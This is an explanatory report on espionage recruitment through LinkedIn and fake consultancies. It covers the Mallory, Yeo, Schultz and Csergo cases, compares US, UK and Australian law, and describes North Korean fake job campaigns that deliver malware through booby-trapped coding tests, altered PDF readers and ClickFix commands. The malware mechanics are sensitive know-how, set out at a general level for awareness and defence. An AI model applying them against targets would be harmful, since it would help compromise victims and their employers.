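The table compares the targets in the Xu, Moinian and Munich cases and also includes an employee of a French aircraft-engine manufacturer. In 2013 Xu had a recruit inside the firm's Chinese plant put malware on the man's work computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France.

| Target | What the target believed at first | What the target knew later | Status of the evidence |
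|---|---|---|---|
| David Zheng, GE Aviation | A university wanted a lecture | That "Qu Hui" was paying him; the FBI interviewed him about six months after the trip | Jury convicted Xu of the attempts against GE |
| French employee | There was no offer to consider | No sign that he knew of the malware when it was planted | Trial evidence in support of the conspiracy counts |
| Shapour Moinian | A recruiter wanted a consultant for China's aviation industry | From March 2017, that he was dealing with the Chinese government | Guilty plea |
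| Scientists in Germany | Some expected to lecture to civilians | Not public | Allegation; prosecutors treat ten scientists as witnesses |

Moinian is the clearest case of a target who learned who he was dealing with and continued. Zheng is harder to classify because nothing in the court's account shows that he recognised an intelligence officer before the FBI visited him, although he might have found it odd that a science association was paying for a university's lecture. He did know before he travelled that GE had not authorised his downloads, and he had explained, in writing or conversation, that he could not share its proprietary information.

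An engineer often cannot find out who is behind an invitation. It is usually much easier to establish whether a document belongs to the employer, and that doesn't depend on whether the host is a university, a competitor or the MSS. Even without suspecting Qu Hui, Zheng could have protected himself by telling GE about the talk and leaving the five documents where they were.

Evidence about what people knew may also be unreliable. Someone who hopes to avoid prosecution has a reason to say he suspected nothing, and a plea agreement contains the admissions prosecutors were willing to accept. The German scientists' status as witnesses suggests investigators think they were deceived, but that status could change, and it doesn't show what each of them guessed when he saw his audience.

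Moinian went to prison and Zheng did not, and knowledge alone does not explain the difference. Moinian supplied material for money and lied about his foreign contacts on official forms. Zheng agreed to help the FBI when it interviewed him, which allowed it to arrest a serving Chinese intelligence officer.

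## When paid consulting becomes a crime

In the United States, Britain and Australia, selling advice to a foreign client is legal, and an adviser whom an intelligence service has thoroughly deceived will usually have committed no offence. An adviser commits a crime by supplying information the law protects, or helping a foreign state in a way the law forbids, while knowing enough about what is happening. How much knowledge is enough differs between the three countries. The main cases below involve online contact and range from the sale of Top Secret documents to the sale of plagiarised reports based on public information.

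### Kevin Mallory

Kevin Mallory had been a covert CIA case officer and an intelligence officer at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. He lost his clearance when he left government in 2012, then started a consulting business. By February 2017 he had missed several mortgage payments. That month a Chinese man posing as a business recruiter wrote to him on LinkedIn about possible work, according to court documents cited by WCNC, an American television station.

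In March and April, Mallory went to Shanghai to meet Michael Yang, who said he worked for a think tank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Jury Convicts Former CIA Officer of Espionage* reports that Mallory quickly concluded Yang was working for Chinese intelligence. Mallory kept dealing with Yang, who gave him a Samsung phone for covert messages. That May, Mallory wrote to Yang, "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid," as quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2019). Mallory received $25,000.

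A camera at a Virginia FedEx shop filmed Mallory scanning documents classified Secret and Top Secret onto a memory card. He paid to have the eight paper copies shredded and hid the card at home, where FBI agents found it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage* says he completed the steps needed to send at least five classified documents from the phone, and that at least two got through. One of the five contained details identifying people who had secretly helped the United States.

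In June 2018 a jury convicted the former CIA officer of conspiring to deliver national defence information, delivering it, attempting to deliver it, and lying to the FBI. The judge later acquitted him of delivery and attempted delivery because prosecutors had not shown that those charges belonged in a Virginia court. The conspiracy conviction was enough for a 20-year sentence. KSL's *Ex-CIA officer gets 20 years for spying for China* reports that prosecutors had asked for life and the defence for ten years.

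Mallory admitted at trial that some of the material was classified. According to Church (2022), in *United States v. Mallory (4th Cir. July 2022)*, he argued that it was so widely known that it no longer counted as national defence information. The jury rejected this, and he lost his appeal in 2022. His argument had some legal basis, because American espionage law does not punish every disclosure of material marked classified.

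### Dickson Yeo

Yeo, the Singaporean who praised LinkedIn's algorithm after his arrest, was a doctoral student when Chinese intelligence officers recruited him in 2015, following a talk he gave in Beijing. He had no American secrets of his own to sell. In the statement of facts filed with his guilty plea, he admitted that he refused to sign a contract with the Chinese military but kept working for the officers.

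In 2018 Yeo created a fake consultancy with the same name as a well-known American firm and advertised jobs. He received more than 400 CVs, over 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. Most of these people did no more than apply for a job. Yeo passed the most interesting CVs to one of the intelligence officers.

The statement describes three Americans whom Yeo persuaded to supply information. A civilian on the F-35B fighter programme, who had told Yeo about his money troubles, discussed what it would mean for Japan to buy the aircraft. An Army officer at the Pentagon received at least $2,000 for a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. A State Department employee received $1,000 or $2,000 for a report on a serving cabinet member. Yeo told his writers that the reports were for clients in Asia.

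The FBI arrested him in November 2019, when he flew back to the United States intending to ask the Army officer for classified information. He pleaded guilty to acting in the country as an agent of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general, and in October 2020 a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Prosecutors did not need to show that any of the reports contained a secret. The Justice Department said the three writers did not know that their work went to the Chinese government, and it announced no charges against them.

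### Korbein Schultz and two sailors

Korbein Schultz was a US Army intelligence analyst at Fort Campbell. In 2022, shortly after he received a Top Secret clearance, someone claiming to represent a geopolitical consultancy contacted him through a freelancing site. The contact first asked him for analysis of American military capabilities and plans, especially concerning Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. Early on, he received $200 for a document on what the Army had learned from the war in Ukraine that might help it defend Taiwan.

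The client then asked for technical manuals and operating procedures, and offered more for exclusive or sensitive material. Schultz supplied at least 92 documents, including manuals for a fighter aircraft and a helicopter, and received about $42,000. He also tried to recruit another Army analyst. According to the Justice Department, he believed his client had links to the Chinese government.

Schultz pleaded guilty in August 2024 to conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information, exporting technical data without a licence, conspiring to export defence articles without a licence, and taking bribes as a public official. A judge sentenced him to seven years in prison in April 2025. The export charges would have applied even if every document had been unclassified.

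Two US Navy sailors also dealt with Chinese intelligence officers who hid their real jobs. Wenheng Zhao's handler posed as a maritime economic researcher and paid him at least $14,866 for information that included plans for a large exercise in the Pacific. Zhao pleaded guilty to conspiracy and bribery and was sentenced to 27 months in prison. Jinchao Wei's handler approached him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast. Wei told another sailor early on that he thought the contact was obviously espionage, and a jury convicted him of espionage in August 2025. His remark greatly helped prosecutors, who seldom have a defendant's own account of what he suspected at the time.

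### Alexander Csergo

The documents in the American cases were plainly sensitive. Alexander Csergo, an Australian IT consultant in Shanghai, sold reports that he had largely copied or made up.

In November 2021 a woman who claimed to work for a Chinese think tank contacted him on LinkedIn. According to Bolza, in *China spy asset complained to Penny Wong about raid*, she said the think tank wanted information that was not publicly available, and he then met two people he knew only as Evelyn and Ken. Over the next 16 months he exchanged thousands of messages with them. Country News reports that he wrote about lithium mining, German politics, defence and security, and that they asked him for private information on the AUKUS submarine partnership and on the Quad, a security group of Australia, India, Japan and the United States.

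Csergo used open sources for his reports and added made-up interviews, including one with the former prime minister Kevin Rudd. He delivered the reports by hand in cafés and restaurants, some of them empty, and received envelopes of cash. He suspected that someone had cleared the cafés for the meetings, according to Taipei Times' *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China* (2026). The payments rose from the equivalent of about $1,000 to more than $6,000, according to the prosecutor's closing speech, reported in Bolza and Wark's *Australian businessman a Chinese spy asset, jury finds*.

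Police searched Csergo's Sydney home in March 2023, three weeks after he returned to Australia, and found a "shopping list" of topics from Ken. In it, Ken asked for facts and rumours in Canberra or Washington and the "real thinking" of top leaders, according to Shepparton News. The judge later found no evidence that Csergo had carried out any espionage relating to the list.

Prosecutors charged Csergo with reckless foreign interference. World Socialist Web Site's *Australian businessman jailed for "reckless" foreign interference* (2026), which strongly opposes the law, reports that they soon dropped an allegation that he had harmed national security. At trial they argued that the relationship with Csergo and his contacts was valuable. His willingness to write may have mattered more than what he wrote, as with the trial report that a fake consultancy requests.

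The defence said Csergo had an ordinary commercial arrangement and had supplied nothing top secret. According to AAP, the Australian news agency, his barrister also said Ken was a postgraduate who wanted to do something different, not an intelligence agent. Csergo told police that he had deliberately given the pair material that was neither real nor confidential, and that he went along with them because he was under Chinese surveillance. The prosecutor replied that Csergo could have gone to the Australian authorities.

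The jury convicted him in March 2026, and he told reporters he would appeal. On 10 September Judge Craig Smith sentenced him to three and a half years, with parole possible from October. He is the first person in Australia to be sentenced for this offence.

The judge found that Csergo had known he was assisting Chinese operatives between May and December 2022. But he found it unproven that Csergo was reckless from the moment he read the LinkedIn message, because recognising an intelligence officer on the site takes training. Csergo may therefore have been innocent at first and become guilty within about six months, while doing much the same work for the same clients.

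### What prosecutors must prove

Britain rewrote much of its espionage law in the National Security Act 2023. The table compares the Act's main offences with those in the American and Australian cases, using simplified versions of the statutory wording.

| Offence | Information | Link to a foreign state | What the person must know | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: delivering national defence information | Relates to national defence and is not public | Goes, or is meant to go, to a foreign government or its agent | Intends it, or has reason to believe it will be used, to injure the US or help a foreign nation | Life, or death in limited cases |
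| US: acting as an undeclared agent | Any, or none | Agrees to work in the US under a foreign government's direction or control | That the work is for a foreign government | 10 years |
| UK: protected information | Restricted to protect the UK's safety or interests, or reasonably expected to be | Conduct is for, or intended to benefit, a foreign power | Knows or ought reasonably to know of the link and that the purpose harms the UK | Life |
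| UK: assisting a foreign intelligence service | Any, or none | May materially assist the service in UK-related activities | Intends to assist, or knows or ought reasonably to know that this is reasonably possible | 14 years |
| Australia: reckless foreign interference | Any, or none | Acts for or with a foreign principal, and some of the conduct is covert or deceptive | Is aware of a substantial risk of, for example, supporting its intelligence work, and takes it without justification | 15 years |

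**Protected information.** American courts have long allowed people to compile public facts, even for a hostile country. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), a federal appeals court overturned the espionage conviction of a man who had gathered reports on the American aviation industry for a German company before the United States entered the Second World War. He had used magazines, newspapers and letters to manufacturers, and the court reasoned that anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have found the same information. It upheld his separate conviction for failing to register as a foreign agent. Mallory similarly argued that his material was widely known, but his documents came from inside the intelligence agencies.

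Neither the British offence of assisting a foreign intelligence service nor the Australian interference offence requires the material to be classified. An accurate summary of newspaper articles can help an intelligence service, and so can an introduction to a well-placed friend. Bolza reports in *Mum sobs as Chinese spy asset loses bid to stay on bail* that, according to the prosecutor, Csergo would have faced a different charge if he had supplied classified material.

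**Acting for a foreign power.** The American agent offence requires an agreement to work under a foreign government's direction or control. It also generally exempts people engaged in lawful commercial transactions, which protects most consultants who write an honest report for a fee. Australia requires a looser link. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Reckless Foreign Interference*, its offence covers work done in collaboration with a foreign principal as well as work that the principal directs, funds or supervises. The Conversation warns that "foreign principal" can include a public university or a business under a foreign government's control, so the law could reach academics and journalists who work with such bodies. But prosecutors would still have to prove covert or deceptive conduct and recklessness, and Csergo's cash, empty cafés and invented interviews were much stronger evidence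 of both than an openly published paper would be.

Under the Australian test, recklessness requires the person to have actually known of a substantial risk, so someone who noticed nothing is not reckless, however foolish they were. Several news reports made this test sound easier to meet than it is by saying the jury found that Csergo "should have suspected" he was dealing with spies. The British test is stricter on the adviser. It depends on what the person ought reasonably to have known given the other facts they knew, so an adviser who saw all the signs and failed to draw the obvious conclusion could be guilty. Australia also has an intentional version of its offence, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, according to Mondaq.

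None of the offences in the table requires payment. Payment matters mainly as evidence, because a fee that rises with the sensitivity of the material suggests that the client wants sensitive material and that the adviser knows it. For a public official like Schultz, however, taking money to break an official duty is itself bribery. In Britain, it is also a separate offence to accept a benefit from a foreign intelligence service if the person knows, or ought reasonably to know, where it comes from. Reasonable payment for goods or services is exempt unless supplying them was a crime.

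### The author of an unclassified report

A retired official might answer an advert and write a report on trade in the Indo-Pacific for $800, using only published sources, without knowing that the consultancy is fake and the report goes to an intelligence service.

She has almost certainly broken no American law. Her report contains no national defence information, and she never agreed to act for a foreign government. The people who wrote reports for Yeo appear not to have been charged, even though at least two of them were in a worse position because they still worked for the government. In Australia, she lacks the awareness needed for recklessness. In Britain, the question is whether the facts in front of her should have made her realise that she might be helping a foreign intelligence service, and a polite email from a consultancy with a working website probably should not have.

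A second or third report can change the answer even if she still uses only public sources. Suppose the client now pays from a stranger's account and asks her to delete their messages and say which of her former colleagues are short of money. In Britain these facts count against her whether or not she recognises their significance. In Australia they make it harder for her to persuade a jury that she never saw the risk. In the United States she could still rely on her sources being public, unless she had agreed to work under the direction of people she knew represented a foreign government. An author who becomes suspicious is therefore safer stopping and reporting the contact than trying, like Csergo, to keep the client happy with worthless material.

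People who say they did not know they were helping spies can still be convicted. A woman employed at Leipzig airport admitted passing on cargo and passenger data but said she had not known it was for espionage. A German court convicted her and gave her a suspended sentence of one year and nine months, according to DW. She had obtained the data through her job, which put her in a weaker legal position than someone who summarises newspapers.

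People who hold clearances can also lose them without a trial. Many government employers require staff to declare foreign contacts and outside income, and someone who conceals a consulting fee on an official form may commit a crime even if the report they were paid for was harmless. The cases against both Mallory and the former Army pilot Shapour Moinian included false statements.

### The engineer with a confidentiality agreement

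An engineer at a private AI company may have no clearance and no duty to the state beyond obeying the law. If she tells a supposed consultancy how her team trains its models, her employer can dismiss her and sue her for breach of contract. The three legal systems differ more on whether she has also committed a crime than they do on the official's report.

American law makes it a crime to take or disclose a trade secret without permission for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, whoever the client is. Economic espionage, a more serious offence, carries up to 15 years and requires the person to intend or know that the act will benefit a foreign government or one of its bodies or agents.

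Linwei Ding's case shows why that extra element matters. Ding, a former Google engineer, took thousands of pages on the company's AI infrastructure, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted him of all the economic espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the Chinese government. The judge thought the evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from that government. The seven theft convictions stood, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, and Ding has appealed. His case was not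 about a fake recruiter, but the same distinction would apply to an engineer who met one. If she honestly believed that her client was a commercial consultancy, a charge of economic espionage should fail, but one of trade-secret theft might succeed.

English law has no general offence of stealing a trade secret, but the National Security Act created an offence for cases involving a foreign power, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Prosecutors must show that the engineer knew, or ought reasonably to have known, both that the disclosure was unauthorised and that it was for a foreign power. Her confidentiality agreement would be strong evidence on the first point. The quality of the cover company could decide the case, because a convincing front gives her less reason to suspect a state. Australia also has a specific offence of dishonestly taking or disclosing trade secrets for a foreign government,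 with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

All these laws require a real trade secret, which is roughly information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to protect. General skill and published methods don't qualify, but the result of a failed training experiment might, even if the engineer has only memorized it. Some technical information is also subject to export controls, which can apply even when the foreign customer is an ordinary business.

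### Why few approaches reach court

Most of the people who make these approaches never enter a country that would arrest them. Australian reports identify Ken and Evelyn only by the names they gave Csergo, and Schultz went to prison while his supposed client remained abroad. Yeo and Xu Yanjun could be arrested only because they traveled, Yeo to the United States and Xu to Belgium.

Many targets have done nothing illegal. They ignored the message, wrote something harmless or reported the contact, as the congressional staff member whom Nimbus Hub approached did. The recruiter is therefore often the only person who could be charged.

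Strong suspicion may not be enough to prosecute. In 2025 British prosecutors dropped charges against two men who were accused of spying for China and denied wrongdoing. They had been charged under a 1911 law that required the information to be useful to an "enemy". A senior official had written that China ran large-scale espionage operations against Britain, but the Crown Prosecution Service decided it lacked suitable evidence. Public Law for Everyone's *No winners in the China espionage blame game* (2025) explains that prosecutors there need a realistic prospect of conviction on each charge. The 2023 Act refers to foreign powers instead of enemies, which removes that obstacle for later conduct.

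A trial can also expose the secrets it is meant to protect. In Mallory's case, the judge let the jury, the parties and witnesses see some evidence that the public could not, and the dispute over this arrangement lasted until the 2022 appeal ruling. An agency that learned of an approach by intercepting messages may prefer to give up a conviction rather than reveal how it intercepted them.

Agencies may also gain more by watching a recruiter than by arresting him. If he doesn't know he has been noticed, he can lead them to other targets, and his questions show what his service does not yet know. The FBI used Xu's correspondence with David Zheng in this way for months before the arrest. Agencies can also warn people, which needs no trial. In November 2025 MI5 named two LinkedIn profiles, "Amanda Qiu" and "Shirly Shen", in a message to members of Parliament, according to Mishcon de Reya's *The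 spy who LinkedIn’d me* (2025).

Australia's security chief has said his agency and the federal police carried out "literally hundreds" of operations against foreign threats from 2020 onwards. By September 2026 the country had convicted two people under its 2018 foreign interference laws. The operations covered much more than online recruitment, so the two figures don't give a conviction rate. The cases that reach court probably overstate how much a typical target gives away, because prosecutors need a suspect they can bring to court and an act they can prove.

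## Job offers that deliver malware

Kevin Mallory, Korbein Schultz and Alexander Csergo each chose to give their contacts something. A recruiter who sends malware only needs the target to open a file or run a program, which even a completely loyal employee might do. The recruiter wants the computer itself, the passwords and cryptocurrency keys stored on it, or a way into the employer's network.

The relationship can therefore be short. *Operation 'Dream Job'* (2020), a report by the Israeli security company ClearSky, describes recruiters who talked to their targets, mainly at defence companies, for several days to several weeks. Once a target had opened the malicious file, the recruiters broke off contact and deleted their profiles. Xu Yanjun, by contrast, waited ten months after the first message to David Zheng before asking for design information.

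ClearSky also explains why job offers work well for delivering malware. People who are thinking of leaving seldom tell their colleagues, so nobody at work can warn them that the offer looks odd. The need for discretion also gives the recruiter an excuse to use the target's personal email, which the employer's security systems don't check. But if the target opens the file on a phone or at home, it may be of no use to an operator who wants access to the company's network. The operators therefore studied each target's daily routine and sent the file when they expected the person to be at work.

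### How an application leads to an infection

In the aerospace and defence campaigns, the malware usually came with what seemed to be a job description or a list of salaries. In one version, the recruiter also supplied a PDF reader, which the operators had altered so that it displayed the document properly but also installed malware. In another, a Word document contained a small program that installed malware. Either way, the target saw a plausible page about a job and had little reason to suspect anything else had happened.

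Software developers are more likely to receive a coding test, which seems normal because real employers often set them. ESET, a Slovak security company, described the method in February 2025. The recruiter gives the applicant access to a private code repository and asks for a new feature or a bug fix. The project is often a copy of a real open-source program with one malicious addition, hidden past the edge of the screen in a part of the code unrelated to the task. Applicants have to run the project to test their work, and running it starts the malware.

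Keeping the repository private probably helps the operators hide it from security researchers. ESET found many of these projects publicly available, but most belonged to victims who had finished the test and uploaded the project to their own accounts. Those victims may have passed the malware on to anyone who later tried their code.

A third lure is a web page for a video interview. In September 2025 ESET described a site where applicants answer several long questions about themselves and then have to record their last answer on video. The site never tries to use the camera, but it displays an error claiming that something is blocking it, with instructions for a fix. Applicants who follow the instructions paste a command into their computer that installs malware. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix. ESET thinks the long form is deliberate, because people who have nearly finished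 an application are reluctant to abandon it. In a simpler variant, the recruiter sends a link to a copy of a real video-conferencing site, where the software download contains the malware.

Operators also hide malware in packages of mostly genuine software. In August 2025 someone uploaded one to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. Its name suggested a release from the chip maker NVIDIA, and it contained two pieces of malware alongside real components of CUDA, the toolkit programmers use to run calculations on NVIDIA chips. ESET does not identify the intended victim. The package may have been meant for AI developers, who use CUDA constantly. But the file that fetched it was named after ClickFix, and one of the malicious programs had a name suggesting a driver update, so the operators may only have wanted something that would pass for a repair on any computer with an NVIDIA graphics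 card.

### From the applicant's computer to the employer

The malware in these coding tests works in two stages. The first program, which researchers call BeaverTail, copies logins saved in the browser and data from cryptocurrency wallets. It then downloads a second program, InvisibleFerret, which lets an operator search for files, upload them and run commands. On Windows it also records what the victim types. The operator can then install AnyDesk, a legitimate remote-control program, to keep access to the computer.

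InvisibleFerret steals saved passwords automatically, but most of its functions run only when the operator sends an instruction, so someone still has to decide which victims deserve more attention. Fake consultancies make a similar choice when they rank CVs by likely access, but InvisibleFerret's operators can rank people by what is already on their computers.

Suppose a developer takes a coding test on her work laptop. The malware copies the passwords saved in her browser, including those for her company's code repository and cloud servers, and an operator tries to log in as her. If the company also requires a code from her phone, the password may not be enough. But an operator who controls the laptop may be able to use the accounts she is already logged in to and read whatever she can read. If she can change the company's software, the operator could try to add malware to a product that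 goes to customers. Taking the test on her home computer would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because many people save work passwords in a browser they also use at home.

Outsourcing makes the employer's customers a particular concern. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, linked 3,136 internet addresses to likely targets of a North Korean group it calls PurpleBravo. It also identified 20 potential victim organisations in AI, cryptocurrency, financial services, IT services, marketing and software development. The group focused heavily on IT and software companies in South Asia, many of which have clients elsewhere. An infected contractor might therefore give the group access to a client that never spoke to a recruiter.

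Aviatrix, a security vendor that summarised the research, says that the activity took place between August 2024 and September 2025 and that victims ran the malicious code on company computers. Recorded Future, however, qualifies its findings with the words "likely" and "potential". Network traffic can suggest that a computer has been in contact with the group without showing what, if anything, the operators took from it.

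### In(ter)ception and Dream Job

The first campaigns targeted aerospace companies. ESET (2020) found that fake recruiters contacted employees of aerospace and military companies in Europe and the Middle East between September and December 2019. They posed on LinkedIn as human resources staff at Collins Aerospace and General Dynamics, two large American contractors. ESET investigated the operation with two of the affected companies and named it In(ter)ception, after one of the malware files.

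The recruiter sent a password-protected archive. Opening the file inside displayed a PDF of supposed salaries and, in the background, set up a task that kept fetching instructions from the attackers. According to ClearSky, the password also helped the recruiter confirm that the file had reached someone who wanted to read it, because a target who asked for the password had evidently tried to open the archive.

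The attackers sent the stolen data to Dropbox. ESET couldn't establish which files they wanted, but the job titles of the people they contacted suggested an interest in technical and business information. In one case they also tried to make money by finding an unpaid invoice in a victim's email and, from a lookalike address, asking the customer to pay it into the attackers' account. The customer questioned the amount and eventually wrote to the victim's real address, which exposed the fraud.

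In the summer of 2020, ClearSky's Dream Job investigation covered a similar campaign that had been running since the start of the year. The recruiters claimed to represent companies such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and BAE. They carefully made a few profiles, each for particular targets, and added contacts from both the supposed employer and the target's real one. One profile copied a real Boeing recruiter. The recruiters also called targets on WhatsApp, sometimes to help when the malicious file wouldn't run. ClearSky considered the calls risky because the wrong accent or slang could have ruined the operation.

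ClearSky assessed that the campaign had infected several dozen companies and organisations in Israel and elsewhere. According to SecurityWeek, Israel's defence ministry said it had prevented an attack on the country's defence manufacturers, but ClearSky maintained that the attackers had succeeded. Both had something to gain from their version, since the ministry was responsible for protecting the companies and ClearSky sells cybersecurity services.

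The two investigations also differed on attribution. ESET found no strong evidence of who was behind In(ter)ception, only hints of a link to Lazarus, a North Korean state hacking group. ClearSky attributed Dream Job to Lazarus "with high probability", partly because its code overlapped with the group's earlier malware. Researchers later treated In(ter)ception as part of Dream Job, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Operation Dream Job*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking methods. The entry describes the combined operation as espionage that Lazarus "likely" conducted against targets in the United States, Israel, Australia, Russia and India.

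A fake aerospace recruiter would not have been enough to identify North Korea as the attacker, because Iranian hackers used the same disguise. ClearSky, citing 2017 research, says the Iranian group APT33 also ran a widespread campaign of impersonating recruiters. The malware's code is better evidence than the lure, because anyone who reads about the lure can copy it.

### An invitation to collaborate

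Security researchers look for flaws in software, and a government can use an unreported flaw to break into computers. Weidemann reported in *New campaign targeting security researchers* (January 2021) that Google had found attackers trying to reach these researchers. Google attributed the campaign to a group backed by the North Korean government.

The attackers lured their targets with an offer of joint research rather than a job. They set up a research blog and several Twitter accounts, which they used to promote one another's posts. The blog analysed flaws that were already public and carried guest articles by real researchers who didn't know whom they were writing for. The attackers also posted a video that supposedly showed them exploiting a flaw in Windows Defender. When viewers pointed out that it was fake, the attackers used a second account to insist that it was real.

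After some conversation, the attackers asked a researcher to work with them on a flaw and sent a programming project. Building the project started hidden malware, as with the later coding tests. The Stack names Alejandro Caceres, owner of the security research company Hyperion Gray, as one of those deceived. His case suggests that expertise in malware offers limited protection when a file seems to come from a colleague and is of a kind colleagues regularly exchange.

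Other researchers became infected just by following a Twitter link to the blog, even though their Windows and Chrome were up to date. Google could not confirm how this worked. These infections belonged to the same campaign but needed no conversation, so they were not covert approaches in the sense used here.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) said the attackers wanted information including exploits and zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker has not yet fixed. Information stolen from one researcher's computer might therefore help them attack many others. On 1 April, Dark Reading's *Google Updates on Campaign Targeting Security Researchers* (2021) reported that the same attackers had continued the campaign after it was exposed, creating a new website with its own social media profiles.

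### The Ronin theft

The largest loss publicly connected to a fake job offer occurred in March 2022 on Ronin, a blockchain (a shared record of transactions) that supports the online game Axie Infinity. Nine trusted computers called validators approved its transactions, and anyone who controlled five of them could move the money.

According to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world's most popular crypto*, people claiming to represent a company encouraged staff at Sky Mavis, the game's developer, to apply for jobs. After several rounds of interviews, a senior engineer received a very generous offer as a PDF. When the engineer downloaded it, spyware entered the company's systems, and from there the hackers took over four validators. They obtained the fifth approval through a permission granted in November 2021, when an organisation that supported the game allowed Sky Mavis to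 sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the following month, but nobody withdrew the access.

The hackers got in through the fake offer, but they could steal so much because one company's systems gave them access to four of the nine validators and the forgotten permission gave them a fifth. A month after the theft, Sky Mavis had increased the number of validators to 11 and said it eventually wanted more than 100.

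Reported losses range from $540 million to $620 million, mainly because the price of the stolen currency changed. The hackers took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USD Coin, according to Statista. This was worth $540 million on 23 March, the day of the theft, and more than $610 million when Ronin announced it on 29 March. USD Coin is designed to stay at one dollar, so ether accounts for the difference:

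- On 23 March: ($540 million − $25.5 million) ÷ 173,600 ≈ $2,960 per ether
- On 29 March: ($610 million − $25.5 million) ÷ 173,600 ≈ $3,370 per ether

The price had risen by about 14% in six days. *Now we know who's behind one of the largest crypto heists* (Daniel, 2022) gives $615 million, and the FBI gave $620 million. The difference probably comes from slightly different prices or rounding, since the number of coins didn't change.

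The evidence that North Korea was responsible is stronger than the evidence for the job offer. According to UPI (2022), the FBI said its investigation had confirmed that Lazarus and APT38, both names for North Korean state hackers, carried out the theft. The US Treasury also added Lazarus's cryptocurrency address to its sanctions list. The Block's account of the job offer comes from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the incident, only one of whom said the approach came through LinkedIn. Sky Mavis declined to comment on how the hack happened. Its published review said an attacker had compromised an employee, who had since left the company, and that staff faced constant phishing on "various social channels". The review is consistent with The Block's account but does not mention a job.

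### Coding tests in large numbers

Dream Job's operators built profiles for individual targets. In 2023, a different campaign, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 named Contagious Interview, began sending coding tests to software developers in much larger numbers. ESET calls the group behind it DeceptiveDevelopment, and Havránek and Kálnai (2025) treat the two names as equivalent in *DeceptiveDevelopment*.

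The recruiters look for developers on LinkedIn, Upwork, Freelancer.com and specialist cryptocurrency job boards. At first they used new profiles, but later switched to established-looking accounts, some of which they may have hijacked from real people. By February 2025 ESET had seen hundreds of victims around the world, from beginners to highly experienced professionals. The operators did not choose victims by country and seemed to want as many as possible, especially people who worked with cryptocurrency.

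The malware is fairly simple, and the operators are often careless. ESET found samples in which they had left development notes or forgotten to disguise their server's address. But they keep changing how they deliver the malware. Some projects contain only a short piece of code that fetches it from elsewhere, which leaves less malicious code for a developer to find when inspecting the project. NVISO's *Contagious Interview Actors Now Utilize JSON Storage Services for Malware Delivery* (2025) reports that the operators had begun to keep the malware on ordinary data-storage services.

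In February 2025 ESET was highly confident that the group worked in North Korea's interests but did not attribute it to any known hacking group. Part of its evidence was that the attackers' accounts on the code-sharing site GitHub and accounts with false CVs, used by North Koreans seeking remote jobs, followed each other. GitHub removed the pages before ESET could record all the evidence. By September ESET had found that one of the group's programs shared large portions of its code with a tool that Lazarus had used against South Korean targets in 2022. This is better evidence of a connection to North Korea, but it doesn't show that the group is part of Lazarus, because ESET thinks the developers probably obtained some of their malware from other North Korean teams.

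### Drone makers in Europe

Dream Job continued alongside the coding tests. ESET's *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025) describes attacks on three defence companies in central and south-eastern Europe. Security Affairs' *Lazarus targets European defense firms in UAV-themed Operation DreamJob* lists them as a metal engineering company, a maker of aircraft parts and a defence contractor, and dates the start of the attacks to March 2025.

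The campaign's usual method, which had changed little since 2020, was to send the target a job description and an altered PDF reader to open it with. ESET says the attackers in these cases "almost certainly" got in by deceiving someone, so the use of a fake offer is inferred from how the campaign normally works. The main malware, which ESET calls ScoringMathTea, was a remote-control program with about 40 commands. ESET had also seen it in attacks on an Indian technology company, a Polish defence company and a British industrial automation company in 2023, and on an Italian aerospace company in September 2025.

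ESET believes the attackers were at least partly looking for designs and manufacturing methods for drones. One of the companies helps produce at least two drone models used in Ukraine, and ESET thinks North Korea may have encountered them on the front line. North Korean soldiers were in Russia at the time, reportedly helping to repel Ukraine's offensive in the Kursk region. The same company is part of the supply chain for advanced single-rotor drones, a type North Korea is developing. One of the malware components also contained the word "drone". These facts make a good case for the motive, but ESET describes it as suspected, and its announcement doesn't identify any stolen designs.

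ESET attributes the attacks to Lazarus with high confidence, partly because they resemble earlier Dream Job attacks that ESET also attributes to Lazarus. That part of the reasoning is a little circular. The repeated use of ScoringMathTea is firmer evidence. ESET researcher Peter Kálnai says the group varies its tools enough to avoid detection but not enough to hide its identity.

### AI companies as bait

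Fake recruiters have begun to exploit the demand for AI work. On 18 September 2026, agencies from the United States, Japan, Australia and Germany jointly warned about a North Korean group they call WaterPlum. Greig (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* that the group posed as AI or blockchain companies. Its recruiters contacted people through social media, gig-work sites and freelance portals, and told them to download files during the interview. They mainly targeted web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists.

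WaterPlum is another name for Contagious Interview, and this attribution has more official backing than the companies' earlier attributions. Seven agencies endorsed it, including the FBI and Germany's two main intelligence services, according to *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (gHale, 2026). Japan's National Police Agency (2026) says the findings came from information supplied by companies and from investigations by its own cyber unit and local police forces.

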